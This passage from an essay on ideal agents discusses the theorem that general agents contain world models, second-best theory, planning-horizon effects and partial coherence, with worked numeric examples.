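Fifty tries correspond to a depth of $n = 101$, because each try takes two subgoals and the first press adds one. The table gives the bound for $p = 0.5$, where it is weakest.

| Permitted failure rate $\delta$ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

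An agent in the bottom row may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, yet at great depth its choices still reveal $p$ fairly accurately. When $k$ is far from the typical number of successes, one route almost always works and the other almost never does. An agent that chose the wrong route would fail too often to meet even this lenient standard.

Rare events are an exception. If $p$ is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 1,001 is about 0.0014, which is more than $p$, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents that pursue only immediate goals need not know the probabilities at all. An agent with a single goal may need almost no model. For example, "Pull B" is an optimal policy for world 2 of the two-lever machine, and it contains no information about what lever A pays.

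No real agent is likely to meet the regret bound for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents that do not, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell with depth at the same rate as the theorem's error bound, $1/\sqrt{n}$. This suggests that low average regret can be enough to recover an accurate model, at least in a small environment.

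One can object that the goals in the proof are peculiar. An agent that chooses well between "at most 15 successes in 50" and "more than 15" has practically been asked for the probability of success, so its answers unsurprisingly reveal it. Richens and colleagues need good performance on only $n$ such goals and suspect that many other sets of tasks would also work, but a system can be very useful without handling any of these sets well. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. A huge table of correct choices would contain it too, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan.

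Later papers have widened the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the restriction to fully observed environments, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems for decisions under uncertainty. Others already rely on the original theorem in settings it does not cover. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate software agents' environments, cites it as showing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, although those environments are neither small nor fully observed. Even where the theorem applies, it does not imply that designers should build the world model as a separate component, because an agent trained without one may acquire the same information.

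### Why moving closer to the ideal can make things worse

A system does not always improve as it becomes more like the ideal agent. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this kind of problem in their general theory of the second best, published in 1956 (Gradoz, 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). If an ideal outcome requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, the best remaining option may violate some of the others too.

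A polluting monopoly shows how this works. Suppose the price that customers will pay starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each unit sold. Each unit costs 2 to make and causes 4 worth of pollution damage that nobody pays for. A monopolist earns most by selling 4 units at a price of 6. That price happens to equal the full cost of a unit, including the damage, so the output is ideal and society gains 8. If a regulator introduces perfect competition but leaves the pollution alone, the price falls to 2, output rises to 8 units and the net gain falls to 0, because the monopoly's high price had been making up for the unpaid damage.

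*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states the general lesson that when two or more conditions fail, correcting one failure may not help, and adding another may. It also criticizes the theory, applying to it an old complaint about economists who fill "imaginary economic boxes". Knowing that flaws can offset each other does not tell a regulator which ones do. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended meeting the ideal conditions one at a time where neither the ideal nor the second-best outcome can be achieved. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this, arguing that the effect of any single change depends on its context. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theory beyond economic policy to the choice of normative principles.

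The same thing can happen to an agent that plans, if it searches further ahead but its model is still wrong. Suppose a robot has five steps. It can pull a lever at each step for a reward of 1, or walk down a corridor in four moves and collect a prize of 10 on the fifth. Any move can fail, and if one does, the robot gets stuck and earns nothing. Once it leaves the lever, it has no time to return. The robot's model gives each move a 90 per cent chance of success, so the corridor appears to be worth $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$.

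| | Robot looks four steps ahead | Robot looks five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct: moves succeed 90% of the time | 5 | 6.56 |
| Model wrong: moves succeed 70% of the time | 5 | 2.40 |

A robot that looks only four steps ahead never considers the prize, so it pulls the lever and earns 5. Looking five steps ahead helps if the robot's model is correct. If the model is wrong, the robot enters the corridor and earns less than half as much, a loss the shorter search avoids. Nan Jiang and colleagues found in 2015 that when a planner estimates its model from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can produce a better policy than the horizon used to score the task.

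A departure from optimal behaviour can also compensate for a bad prior. The dogmatic agent described earlier keeps pulling the lever that gives a reward of 0.2 and never tries the one that gives 1, because it expects to be punished for doing so. If a fault made it choose a lever at random on one pull in ten, it would try the better lever after about 20 pulls on average, discover its mistake, and then average 0.96 per pull. Repairing the fault at the start would bring the agent closer to the Bayes-optimal ideal but cut its reward by almost four fifths. If the punishment were real, the same fault would be disastrous.

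These examples apply to proposals to improve AI systems by making them more like AIXI, such as adding explicit search to a language model. Adding search may well help, but the resemblance to AIXI is not a sufficient reason to expect it to. Whether it helps depends on how accurate the model's predictions are for the plans the search finds.

### When approaching the ideal pays

The philosopher Julia Staffel asks when it is worth becoming more rational without becoming perfectly rational, most fully in her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019). Her main example is coherence, the requirement that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. She and Glauber De Bona showed in 2018 that one way of moving closer to coherence both makes beliefs more accurate and exposes their holder to smaller guaranteed losses from bets.

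Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. If they pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever happens. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between each degree of belief and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

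| Confidence in rain, no rain | Guaranteed loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | none | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Moving both figures towards 0.5 improves accuracy at every stage, whatever the weather. The person in the bottom row also becomes coherent, but by lowering only one figure, and is less accurate than before if it stays dry. Only some ways of moving closer to the ideal reliably help. For the robot in the corridor, it is safe to correct the model first and then extend the search.
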